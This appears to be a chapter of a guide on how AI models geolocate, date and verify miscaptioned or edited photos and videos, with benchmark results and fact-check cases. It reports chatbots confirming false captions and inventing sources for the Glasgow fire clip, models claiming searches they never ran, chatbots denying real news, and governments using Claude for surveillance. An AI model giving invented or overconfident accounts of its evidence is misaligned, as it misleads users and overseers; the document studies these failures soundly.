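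In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's own holiday photos, with Google Lens as the control. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) summarises the results: a few ChatGPT models, led by o4-mini-high, narrowly beat Lens, and the rest did worse. In August, Bellingcat compared 24 models after dropping five photos it had published, and Google's AI Mode came first. It was the only model to identify the beach at Noordwijk, which GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes placed in France. Most models invented something at some point. Twenty or 25 photos are too few to rank the models precisely, but the change of leader in two months shows how quickly a recommendation can go out of date.

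Anthropic's test from September 2026 is far larger. Models had to place 6,000 Flickr photos from the image alone, without tools or metadata.

| Model or players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01% | 151 km | Not reported |

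The players' figure is only a rough comparison because it comes from Street View scenes they could explore. Still, the best models now seem at least as good as very strong players at roughly locating outdoor photos. But Mythos Preview was more than a kilometre out on three-quarters of the photos. Its guesses would often be close enough to question a caption that names the wrong country, but not to confirm a street.

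In a benchmark that appeared in November 2026, Mao and colleagues found that people still did better than models. They let 23 models turn, zoom and walk through Street View. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The two results don't conflict, because this benchmark included neither Mythos model and compared the models with stronger players.

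Precision is the main weakness in this benchmark too. The five models that were best at naming places got the country right in 81.5% to 88.9% of cases, but the street in only 27.3% to 45.5%. The street figures are uncertain because the benchmark had just 11 street questions.

Letting the models search the web or move around didn't always help. Web search improved the scores of seven of the 13 models on the championship rounds, but only four on the other set of locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its allowance on searches and scored zero in all 42 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it couldn't move around. An assistant with a limited number of steps should therefore examine the image it has before searching or moving around, and keep enough steps to finish.

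These scores also reward guessing on weak evidence, which an assistant should avoid. In GeoGuessr, any guess earns more than "I do not know". Someone checking a caption is better off with "unknown" than with a confident guess at the wrong city.

Accuracy also varies by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models did better on images from North America and Western Europe, and on urban, outdoor scenes with recognisable landmarks. *Where on Earth?* (2025) measured scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. A model's success in locating a street in Paris is therefore weak evidence that it can locate a village in Sudan.

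### How well models find dates

Dating footage is harder than locating it. Wasi and colleagues tested models on 1,455 photos from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. The best scores were 77.59% for the country and 33.74% for the time of day. Some models tended to answer in round hours, which suggests that they were guessing rather than using the shadows. The newest models tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were from 2025, so current ones may do much better.

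Models can also date a picture by its style. *Seeing Time* (2026) found that they often relied on whether an image was in colour or greyscale. Anyone can convert a new photo to greyscale, so this clue can't be trusted when the poster may want to deceive.

For older pictures, the year can help identify the place. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a rally photo in which joke signs mentioned one of the Beatles. The signs dated the photo to 1966, and the history of rallies in San Francisco's Union Square then suggested the location. In a follow-up test of six models, information about time helped five to place photos, but information about place helped only two to find the year. Working out the place first is a good rule when using shadows and seasons, but a poster or slogan that can be dated may be a better starting point for a historical photo.

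### Teaching an agent to search for a place

A model with a search tool still has to learn which part of a picture to search for and which results to trust. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to make these decisions. The model can zoom in, run a reverse image search on part of the picture, or search the web with text. After each search, it must list the results it considers useful, if any.

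The training data came from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, which tried to place photos with known coordinates using the same tools. Li and colleagues discarded attempts that ended too far from the truth. Kimi-K2.6 then marked each image-search result as useful or not, and redrew search boxes that had taken in the whole picture. The small model first learned to match four million photos with coordinates, then copied 4,427 of the successful searches. Finally it practised with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it both for the final location and for the steps on the way:

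- **Where to look.** The reward rises with the overlap between the model's search box and the labelled one, but only if the overlap is large enough.
- **What to query.** Each valid text query earns a fixed amount. This encourages the model to search, but it doesn't distinguish a clever query from a dull one.
- **Which results to trust.** The reward is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the model's list with the labels and runs from −1 to 1.

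Basing the reward on MCC rather than F1 keeps the model from earning a reward by marking every result as useful. Suppose that three of ten results are useful. If the model marked all ten, its F1 score would be 0.46, but its MCC would be zero. If it marked two of the three useful results and nothing else, its MCC would be about 0.76.

The finished model placed 48.3% of 2,997 test photos within 25 km, up from 32.3% for the original model without tools. Adding the tools alone raised the original to 36.0%, but about ten of the 16 points gained came from the first stage of training, in which the model learned locations and did no searching. In a separate comparison using the easier training examples, the model scored 45.4% with all the rewards and 42.2% with rewards for only the final answer and format. Removing the reward for trust lowered the score by 1.8 points, removing the one for queries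 lowered it by 2.4, and removing the one for where to look made no difference at 25 km.

A correct answer can depend on how a model judges search results. In one example, an image search correctly linked a sculpture to Zuccotti Park in New York. The original model rejected the match because it mistook the buildings for Chicago's, and answered Chicago. The trained model accepted the match, confirmed it with a text search and answered New York.

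On a second set of photos, mostly everyday scenes with few landmarks, the trained model placed only 27.5% within 25 km, while an older system that compares photos with a database placed 35.9%. Footage of an ordinary street after an explosion may be closer to this second set. The final reward is never higher for "unknown" than for a guess, so an assistant that learned to search this way would still need to learn when to stop without an answer.

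### Using news articles when image search finds nothing

A search engine may find no copy of a news photo online, even when newspapers covered the event. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) used 88,859 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* to try to work out where and when such photos were taken.

For each article NewsRECON searches, a language model has already written up to five captions describing pictures that could plausibly illustrate it. NewsRECON finds the captions that best fit the photo, then reorders the articles by how well their locations fit. To work out the date, it groups articles from the same place and short period, and ranks the groups. It then gives the place and date of the top article as its answer.

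On a test set of *New York Times* photos, with the articles that contained them removed, its first answer gave the exact location for 30.0% of the photos and the exact date for 3.2%. The vision-language model Qwen2.5VL gave the exact location for 32.5% and the exact date for 3.2% from the photo alone. When it was also given the top three articles, those figures rose to 35.5% and 4.8%, and many of the wrong dates moved closer to the correct ones.

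The method is most useful when reverse image search finds nothing. This was the case for 172 of the 624 photos in the earlier test of COVE. On those photos, Qwen2.5VL with NewsRECON scored more than eight points higher than COVE on a 100-point measure of how close the predicted date and place were to the correct ones. COVE did better on the full set because it could use pages containing the actual image.

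Across the full test set, the articles helped more than they harmed, but in a sample of 50 photos examined more closely, they corrected five wrong locations and made six right ones wrong. In the Zuccotti Park case, a model ignored good evidence because of how the buildings looked. In the sample, another model made the opposite mistake and gave up a correct answer because of an unrelated article.

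An article that doesn't mention the photo is only a lead. An assistant should use it to find street names and other photos of the event, then compare the fixed features of those places with the ones in the photo.

### Public events and private people

The methods used to locate footage of a riot can also locate someone's home. Anthropic points out that much of the information is already online, and that most people have been protected because analysts' time is expensive. People linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran have used Claude to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

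Zhang and colleagues built GEO-Detective to measure this risk in ordinary photos. It estimates how hard a photo is to locate, then combines a model's own knowledge with cropping and reverse image search. It named the country correctly 11.1% more often than the models did on their own and cut "unknown" answers by more than half. The same ability would help a fact-checker, so limiting it would affect both uses.

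Whether an assistant should work out where an image or video was recorded depends on whom the answer could expose. A caption about a bombing, a protest or a flood is a claim about a public event, and an assistant should test it. A selfie at a bedroom window usually involves no such claim, and someone who asks where it was taken may be looking for the person in it. The wording of the question reveals little about the asker's purpose, because a stalker can write "Is this really in Leeds?" as easily as a journalist can.

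Footage of a public event can also endanger the person who recorded it. If someone filmed soldiers from a balcony, working out the camera's position may identify the flat. The assistant can confirm the square without giving the building. Each level of detail has a price:

| Answer | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The exact camera position | It may lead someone to a witness or a home |
| The public place or city | Other people can't fully repeat the match |
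| Only whether the caption fits | The user doesn't learn the true location, and repeated questions can still narrow it down |
| No location at all | A false caption may go uncorrected |

For most captions about public events, an approximate location is enough, because few captions depend on the camera's exact position. When the picture centres on a private person, the assistant should decline to work out where it was taken, even if it could. It can still explain which details would reveal the location, so that people can hide them before posting.

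Zhang and colleagues also put a visible notice on photos saying geolocation was not allowed. Both the models and the agent then refrained from guessing. This could protect people from casual searches, but a stalker could crop the notice out, and someone spreading a false caption could add one to prevent a check. An assistant should take such a notice seriously on a photo of a private person, but the notice shouldn't stop it from checking a caption about an airstrike.

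## Checking real video that has been cut, reordered or given new words

A caption can give the right place, date and people and still mislead if someone has edited the video. In a clip that spread online, a man bursts the balloons that a child is selling on the street. Free Press Journal's *Viral Video Claims Indian Man Bursting Child's Balloons* reports that in the longer version, he pays for the damage and advises the child to go home and focus on playing and studying. Posts had described the man as Indian, but he pays with 1,000 Bangladeshi taka, so the missing part also gives a clue to the location.

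### What each kind of edit leaves behind

| Edit | Possible traces in the clip | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed beginning, middle or end | An abrupt start or stop, or a jump in someone's position | A longer copy, or someone else's recording |
| Reversed order of events | Clocks, shadows or damage that go backwards | The original sequence |
| Clips joined from several places | Changes in light, weather, clothes, background noise or picture quality | A separate source for each scene |
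| Replaced or added sound | Lips that don't fit the words | The same moment with its original sound |
| False subtitles or translation | Often nothing, for viewers who don't know the language | An independent transcript and translation |
| AI-generated scene | Sometimes nothing visible | An earlier copy without it |

A video with replaced speech or AI-generated scenes goes beyond miscaptioning, because part of it is no longer authentic. But a checker exposes it in much the same way, by finding the original.

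In January 2021 Donald Trump Jr. posted a video in which Joe Biden appeared lost and confused on a stage. Funke (2021), in *Donald Trump Jr. tweets altered video of Joe Biden event*, compared it with the original and found that someone had cut out closing remarks. Footage from another angle showed that Biden was standing there because he was waiting for other people to leave the stage.

Sometimes a clip itself shows that someone has reordered it. In a 2020 video about online meetings of left-leaning groups, the time shown in a chat box beside the speakers jumped from 7:22 p.m. back to 6:17 and then forward to 8:08. But PolitiFact's *Video makes it look left leaning groups plotted* notes that the full context of the discussions was unknown without the original footage. An assistant that also lacks the footage can report that the video was cut, but it can't say what was removed.

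Joining two passages can change the meaning of a speech without altering a word. In a 2024 documentary, the BBC combined three quotes from two parts of Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021. It left out a section in which he said he wanted supporters to demonstrate peacefully, according to PBS's *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will go to trial in 2027*. In the first part, Trump told the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol and cheer on members of Congress. In the second, more than 50 minutes later, he said, "We fight like hell," according to Arise News' *Trump files $5bn defamation lawsuit against BBC over edited Panorama documentary*.

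A post on X in March 2026 accused the BBC of using AI to fabricate Trump's January 6, 2021, remarks. Payne (2026), in *BBC Did NOT Use AI To Fabricate Trump's Jan. 6, 2021, Remarks*, points out that Trump's own lawsuit alleges only misleading editing. An assistant should explain that Trump said the words, but not in the order shown in the edited video.

When someone has replaced the speech in a video, a checker can look for the same footage with its original sound. In one video, Donald Trump appeared to criticise the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, but his lips didn't match the words. Full Fact's *Fake video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer's leadership is AI-generated* matched the footage to part of a November 2025 speech where he explained Republican election losses. In a clip from August 2026, a migrant supposedly just rescued from the English Channel appeared to ask in English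 for money, a free house and an English woman. Malashenko (2026) found in *FAKE Video REPLACED African Migrant's Original Words* that the footage was two years old and the man had been speaking Arabic.

Added sounds also need to be checked against the original video. Thompson (2026), in *Edited Audio Has Fart Sounds NOT In Original Video*, traced a doctored clip of Trump returning to the White House to a joke account on TikTok. People elsewhere were sharing the clip as evidence about his health, even though copies still had TikTok's watermark.

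### A procedure for edited video

1. **Split the clip into scenes.** Note where each shot starts and ends, and listen as well as watch.
2. **Mark the breaks.** Look for sudden changes in sound, light, setting, clothing and picture quality. A cut isn't evidence of deception, since ordinary news reports are full of them, but it shows where footage may be missing or come from somewhere else.
3. **Search for each scene separately.** Run a key-frame search on every scene, because finding the source of one says nothing about the next.
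4. **Find the longest version and the earliest one.** The longest copy often contains what a cut removed, but someone may also have added to it. In a viral video from May 2026, a kilt-wearing electrician threatens to shut everything down and storms off, and then the power goes out. Thompson (2026), in *Blackout Scene ADDED To Later Copies Of Video Of Kilt-Wearing Electrician*, found a copy from four days earlier with no blackout. Someone had added that ending with AI.
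5. **Compare the versions side by side.** Line them up at a moment that appears in both. Check that the people and objects match, then look for anything missing, added or moved, and compare the sound. Finally, write down what the edited version leads viewers to believe that the original doesn't support.
6. **Transcribe and translate the speech without using the subtitles.** Then compare the result with the subtitles and caption.

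Most models process a sample of frames rather than the whole video, so they can miss short shots. If a model takes 64 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, for example, the frames are more than nine seconds apart. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, instead measure how similar each frame, and any text on it, is to the next, and keep the frames around the points where that similarity changes most. Without this method, their system's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.1% on one set of short news videos and from 86.6% to 84.0% on another. The method can miss gradual changes.

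Models may also mistake routine editing for manipulation. When Yu and colleagues tested three models on 60 authentic videos, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged 5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 16.7%. False alarms were more common with product reviews and scenes of daily life, which often contain casual cuts.

### Why a search for the story finds the false story

Searching for a description of what happens in an edited video can miss the original, because the editor decided what seems to happen. If someone cuts the provocation from a clip of a clash at a protest, a viewer will search for "unprovoked violence" and find other posts that describe it that way. The full recording probably has a different title.

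In one of Yu and colleagues' test videos, an editor had turned a film about restoring a leather sofa into a review of a cleaner that ruins the sofa. Their system found the source, titled *Leather Couch Cleaning and Restoration*. A search for "cleaner ruins sofa" would more likely have found complaints about other products.

Their instructions therefore tell the model to search for details that are probably authentic, such as a person's name, a venue or a programme, and to leave out anything that may be AI-generated. The query should be 5 to 12 words long and read like a video title. Added subtitles are a poor source of search terms because the editor often put the false story there.

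### What the speaker actually said

In April 2026 an X user posted a 51-second clip of the Saudi foreign minister, Faisal bin Farhan, speaking Arabic. According to the post, he said the era of relying on the United States had ended and asked how Trump could protect Saudi Arabia. Malashenko (2026), in *Saudi Minister Did NOT Say 'How Can Trump Protect Us'*, transcribed the clip with the speech-recognition program Whisper and translated the transcript with three tools. In all three translations, bin Farhan speaks generally about pursuing Saudi interests in the West and the East and never mentions Trump.

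Malashenko then found a longer recording, which an Egyptian television channel had uploaded on December 9, 2022, when Joe Biden was president. The clip matched a passage that began 38 minutes in. The quote was also missing from a new transcript of the longer recording and from YouTube's automatic one. This second step matters because the three translations all came from one transcript, so they would have repeated any mistake in it.

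The machine translations weren't perfect. In one, the benefits of cooperation are "also for America", while in the others Saudi Arabia shares them with America. That difference doesn't matter when someone has invented whole sentences. If the dispute is over a single phrase, though, the assistant should tell the user that a fluent speaker needs to check it.

A dubbed voice is harder to judge when it is partly faithful to the original. The fact-checking site Dubawa examined an English-language video of Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso, and found an AI dub over real footage. In the original speech, he encouraged young people to pursue science and innovation. The dub kept this theme but made it harsher, adding a question about whether Africans had become "dumber". An assistant should tell the user that the voice is synthetic and which parts of the message are in the original speech.

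Subtitles can also mislead the model that is supposed to check them. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models short recordings, each with a transcript that had one wrong detail, such as a number. Billa warned the models that the transcript might be incorrect and told them to answer from what they heard.

| How the model received the speech | Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong text | GPT-4o followed the wrong text |
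|---|---|---|
| As audio | 16.6% | 23.2% |
| As a separate Whisper transcript | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The figures for separate transcripts exclude the roughly 7% of recordings in which Whisper misheard the key detail. Separate transcription therefore has its own errors, but the false text doesn't cause them. When Gemini was asked to transcribe the speech within the same prompt, it followed the false text more often, with the rate rising from 19% to 33% on the English and Japanese recordings. Across the full test, Gemini followed the false text in 8.1% of English cases and 31.8% of Chinese ones.

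Both models are old, but other tests suggest the problem is broader. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) gave ten models a video, a sound and a text that all identified the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced one of the three. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points when the text was wrong and 6.1 when the video was wrong, but hardly changed when the sound was wrong. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that leading open models did little better than chance on several tests of matching speech to pictures. In an example from *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted the soundtrack of one accident compilation as matching the video of another.

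An assistant should extract the audio and transcribe it with a separate program that is not given the caption or subtitles. A model's assessment that the sound matches the picture is weak evidence that a camera recorded both at once.

### How well models explain edited videos

Yu and colleagues made 222 misleading videos covering nine kinds of manipulation and released them in June 2026 as a test called EVID-Bench. Professional editors made 150 of them by cutting and joining real footage, and the other 72 contain AI-generated faces, objects or scenes.

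A model receives 64 frames from a suspect video and writes one search query. The system retrieves a YouTube video and compares 16 frames from each video to discard unrelated results. If the two seem related, the model compares 64 frames from each and lists what is false in the suspect video. It then decides whether it has explained the manipulation or needs to search again for missing evidence.

Each video has three to five false points, based on the changes its maker introduced. One score is the percentage of all these points that the model finds, and the other is the percentage of videos in which it finds every point. For example, a model that finds all four points in one video and three of four in another scores 87.5% for points and 50% for videos.

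GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, with 61.43% of points and 43.24% of videos.

| Manipulation | Points found by GPT-5.5 | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| Face swapped | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| AI-generated scene inserted | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Object added, removed or replaced with AI | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Important part cut out | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| Order changed to reverse cause and effect | 55.3% | 36.0% |
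| Shots rearranged to give a false impression | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| Unrelated videos joined into one story | 82.2% | 51.9% |
| Footage added to exaggerate or play down an event | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Real event spliced into a false context | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The false-context videos are closest to miscaptioned media, since the editor uses splicing to give a real event the wrong time, place or attribution. GPT-5.5 fully explained 84.0% of these, but only 8.3% of the videos with AI-generated insertions. A search can find the source of a spliced scene, but a generated scene has no source, so the model has to find the surrounding footage and notice that the scene isn't in it. The researchers also kept only videos in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to spot the manipulation by eye, which lowered the scores on AI-generated material.

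Three researchers with video-editing experience had the opposite difficulty. In a sample of 54 videos, they found 64.8% of the points in the AI-generated group but only 48.0% in videos joined from several sources. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that an assistant and a person could usefully check each other's work.

### Where the investigations went wrong

The models' explanations often focused on a prominent but irrelevant detail. In one video, an editor had rearranged a comparison of two cameras so that the DJI Pocket 4 seemed clearly better than the iPhone 17 Pro Max. Qwen3-VL's explanation was that the video was deceptive because the iPhone was fictional. Both products were real, and the model had missed the reordering.

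When a video contained AI-generated scenes, models tended to attribute them to editing. Someone had inserted several into a laptop review, including one of a student drinking coffee in a library. Gemini 3 Flash found the original review but attributed the extra material to two other technology channels. A model that finds an unfamiliar scene should treat "from another video" as a guess until it has found that video.

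The system also made the opposite mistake. One video joined cycling footage from the Tokyo and Paris Olympics into a single race. The system explained this correctly from 64 frames, but from 128 it reported that someone had digitally altered the riders' jerseys. In the sofa video, it found all four false points at 480p but only one at 720p, where it focused on subtitles and shot order.

Some models stopped too early because they assumed that finding the source was enough. In one case, an editor had recut a comparison of power tools so that the weaker brand seemed to win. Qwen 3.5 Plus found the original on the official channel, saw that the frames matched and stopped searching. It identified the problem as inaccurate text overlays and missed the false result. Training may help models decide when to stop, and *FactGuard* (2026) describes a system that learns when to gather more evidence. Before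 stopping, an assistant can also check whether the differences it has found explain why a viewer would believe the false story.

EVID-Bench can't show how often an assistant would succeed with clips that users send. It uses only videos created for the test, mostly from originals that are still on YouTube, whereas the source of a real clip may be in a private chat or on a deleted account. The models received no audio, so the results cover replaced speech and false translations only where subtitles were visible. Each kind of manipulation has only 23 to 27 videos, so one video changes a score by about four percentage points. Companies have also released newer models since the test. Requiring models to find every point is stricter than many users need, since someone asking about the balloon clip mainly wants to know that the man paid the child.

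## Weighing the evidence and giving a verdict

In early March 2026, while Iran was firing missiles at Israel, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted video of it on X and described it as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv. The footage was genuine, so judging the caption meant identifying the city in the video.

Chatbots from three companies misidentified footage of a Glasgow fire in different ways. According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok agreed with the caption and told users they were seeing "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building". In Full Fact's trial of other chatbots, ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but said the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted the footage on October 26, 2024, after a fire in a residential building. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it old footage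 from October 2024.

The answers from ChatGPT and Gemini would have led a user to doubt, correctly, that the clip showed the war. But the reason they gave was false, and anyone who repeated it would have been correcting one false claim about the clip with another.

### From the caption to the answer

The caption claims that the fire was in Tel Aviv, and its timing implies that the fire was recent and connected with the war. Two of the usual checks would not have shown that the caption was false. Searching for a copy from before the war would have found nothing, because the fire was only days old. Checking the news would have confirmed that Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv, as Deutsche Welle noted that week, but would not have shown where the clip came from.

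Full Fact settled the question by matching the clip to a video posted by Vyro Media, which the BBC had also used. An assistant could have run a reverse image search on a sharp frame, opened the results and compared the pictures. If the search engines had not indexed the clip yet, the assistant could have searched that day's news for large city-centre fires, which would probably have led it to Glasgow. It could then have compared the building with pictures from there.

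Full Fact used that slower method to check a still photo from the scene, which Grok had repeatedly labelled AI-generated. The charity geolocated the photo to a street near the station and matched its details with other images and reports. Grok later generated an apology acknowledging that it had misidentified the video.

A rule against reporting a match without a link to the matching page would have stopped ChatGPT's answer. The outlet, date and street name made the answer look well researched, but ChatGPT had no matching page to link to.

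### Putting numbers on the evidence

Probability theory gives a way to combine findings that point in different directions. It is easiest to work with odds, where even odds (1 to 1) mean a probability of 50%:

odds after a finding = odds before it × (chance of the finding if the caption is true ÷ chance of it if the caption is false)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the assistant starts at even odds that the Glasgow clip's caption is true. It searches for an earlier copy and finds none. If this happens 90% of the time when a caption is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the odds become 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69%. The empty search makes the caption more likely to be true, but still far from certain.

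Next the assistant notices a fixed feature of the building, such as a carved sandstone front, that is 50 times as likely in central Glasgow as in Tel Aviv. The odds for Tel Aviv fall to 2.25 ÷ 50 = 0.045, a probability of about 4%. The order of the two checks doesn't affect the result. The second check changes the odds far more because the feature is much more likely in one city than the other, so an assistant short of time should look for checks like it.

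The calculation treats Glasgow as the only alternative to Tel Aviv. If Glasgow accounted for only a tenth of the ways the caption could be false, and the feature were no more common in the other places than in Tel Aviv, the probability would fall only to about 28%. Glasgow is a serious alternative because of news of a large fire there that same week. A model that has merely thought of a similar-looking city has much weaker grounds for rejecting the caption.

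The starting point also matters:

| Probability the caption is true at the start | After the empty search | After the matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 1% |
| 50% | 69% | 4% |
| 80% | 90% | 15% |

Someone who initially trusted the person who posted the video would still be at 15% after both checks, and would want a third check before calling the caption false.

All these inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured how often a carved sandstone front appears in footage from either city, and two careful people could easily choose 20 and 200 instead of 50. The 0.4 is a particularly poor fit for this case. It makes sense for recycled footage, which a search has a fair chance of finding, but this footage was new and filmed somewhere other than where the caption claimed. A search for old copies would have found nothing whether or not the caption was true, so the probability should have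 stayed close to 50%. An assistant that works this way should ask what kind of false caption each check could detect.

The assistant should also not share its probability estimates with the user. "There is a 4.3% chance that this is Tel Aviv" looks like a measurement, but the figure comes from three guesses.

### Findings that aren't independent

Multiplying the ratios works only if each finding adds something that the earlier ones did not. Suppose the building also has tall sash windows, which are also 50 times likelier in Glasgow. Multiplying again would take the probability from 4% to 0.09%. But buildings with that kind of sandstone front often have tall sash windows, so once the assistant has counted the sandstone, the windows may be only twice as likely in Glasgow, which would lower the probability to about 2%.

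Agreement between chatbots needs the same treatment, since they may rely on the same pages. A user who asked ChatGPT and Gemini about the Glasgow clip would have gotten "October 2024" from both and might have taken the second answer as confirmation.

Even ten reliable articles about missiles hitting Tel Aviv should hardly change the assistant's view of this clip. They make it more likely that real footage of fires there exists, but also that people will pass off other fires as Tel Aviv, because such posts get attention when the strikes are in the news. These two effects roughly cancel out.

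### Four verdicts and what each one needs

Some professions have tried to give words such as "probable" a fixed meaning. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* gives a scale on which "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5. On that scale, looking once at the building would move the caption on the Glasgow clip from "probable" to "almost certainly not".

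Fixed meanings are useful because readers otherwise supply their own. But a word for a probability doesn't tell the user what lies behind it. A caption could be "probable" because someone has matched the street, or only because most captions from that account turn out to be accurate. For miscaptioned media, it is better to tie each verdict to a minimum of evidence:

| Verdict | What it means | Least evidence needed |
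|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The footage shows the event in the caption, and every claim that matters is right | A reliable source that ties this recording to the event, or a matched place with independent evidence of the date and event, and no unexplained conflict |
| Contradicted | The footage does not show what the caption describes | One decisive finding that the user can check, such as a reliably dated copy from before the event or a match with another place |
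| Partly right | The footage shows the event, but the caption gets something important wrong | Enough to confirm the event, and a decisive finding against the wrong detail |
| Not established | The evidence does not support any of the other verdicts | A list of the checks the assistant ran and what each one found |

"Contradicted" is the easiest verdict to justify because one false claim is enough to make a caption wrong. For example, people took street vendors in a Madrid video for looters in Paris. Lead Stories found that the video was on X by October 11, 2026, before the French riots, with a caption criticising the vendors in Madrid. Either the date or the location was enough to reject the Paris claim. For the red lights supposedly filmed at RAF Lakenheath, the date alone was enough for Full Fact to reject the caption, regardless of what the lights were.

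"Partly right" is the easiest verdict to misuse. It suits a genuine photo of a protest by a few hundred people with a caption that says thousands, but not a false picture of a true event. On October 8, 2026, an attack on Riyadh's airport destroyed a Saudia airliner, and a video that seemed to show the missile hitting it then spread. Lead Stories found that the video was fake and that the real photos showed only the aftermath. A user who read "partly right" might reasonably conclude that the video was genuine. It is clearer to say in one sentence that the video is fake but the airliner really was destroyed.

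A verdict of "not established" can mean that the assistant found almost nothing, or that it found good evidence on both sides, such as a street that matches the caption and a copy that seems to predate the claimed event. The assistant might put the probability that the caption is true near 50% in both cases, but it should tell the user which case applies, because conflicting evidence gives them something to follow up.

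The answer should state whether the media is authentic on a separate line from the four verdicts. In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected the caption on real footage of a market fire but wrongly called the footage AI-generated, so anyone who believed it would have distrusted a real recording.

### A weak answer and a good one

Suppose a user sends the Glasgow clip and asks, "Is this Tel Aviv?" A weak answer might read:

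> This appears to be real footage of firefighters at a major blaze. The post says it was filmed in Tel Aviv, and reports confirm that missiles have recently struck the city. Some details fit that location, but I can't rule out others. Misleading content often circulates during conflicts, so it's important to check trusted sources before sharing.

Every sentence in the answer could be true. The fire was real, missiles had struck Tel Aviv, and smoke and fire engines could appear in almost any city. But a reader would conclude that the caption was probably right. The answer starts with the video's authenticity, which the user didn't ask about, and then presents a report of the war as if it supported the caption. The final warning could apply to any video.

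An assistant that had opened the two pages and compared the frames could write this instead:

> No, this is a fire near Glasgow Central Station, not in Tel Aviv. The footage is real. The same clip appears in a video posted by Vyro Media (link), which the BBC also used (link), and the building and flames match in the three frames I compared. I haven't matched the street to a map. A reliable copy from before the Glasgow fire, or a matching street in Tel Aviv, would change this answer.

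The finding comes first, so someone who reads only one sentence still gets it. The user can open the links and compare the pictures. The assistant says which check it skipped. This takes little effort and makes the rest easier to trust. It should base that statement on the record of its tool calls, because a model that describes its method from memory may list searches it never ran.

The good answer also contains caveats, but each one is about something that could change the verdict. A caveat such as "I haven't matched the street to a map" passes this test, but an assistant should delete one such as "It's important to check trusted sources." When a finding is as solid as an identical earlier copy, hedging it with "appears" or "may" only encourages the reader to ignore it.

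### What developers' guidelines ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, asks Claude to be calibrated: to acknowledge what it doesn't know and avoid "more or less confidence than it actually has". An assistant breaks this rule if it presents a guess as fact, or if it has found the original media and still says "I can't be sure".

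The same document forbids creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implication. The weak answer above does all three. If the model kept it vague to avoid an argument about the war, it would also count as what Anthropic calls epistemic cowardice. Another rule is that the final answer shouldn't contradict the reasoning that led to it, so a model that concludes in its reasoning that the clip is from Glasgow can't tell the user that the location is unclear.

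OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version with each one's level of authority. "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" are at the user level, while "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the level that is easiest to override. According to the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), customisation should never override anything above the guideline level. If the levels hadn't changed by then, OpenAI's own customisation of ChatGPT should not make it lie about a clip, but could make it sound surer than it would by default. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow such principles but doesn't require it, so a news app that runs on the same model as ChatGPT may answer differently.

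A written rule does not show how a model behaves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and may have favoured its own, although people had reviewed the prompts and marking guides. Guo and Wolfe also warn against reading much into the absolute scores, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance.

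The public test covers only text, in simple everyday situations, which is the larger gap for someone with a suspicious video. OpenAI measures behaviour with images and tools internally. A model could score well on the public test and still falsely claim to have run a reverse image search.

### Breaking news

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and said sensational claims about the event probably came from misinformation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

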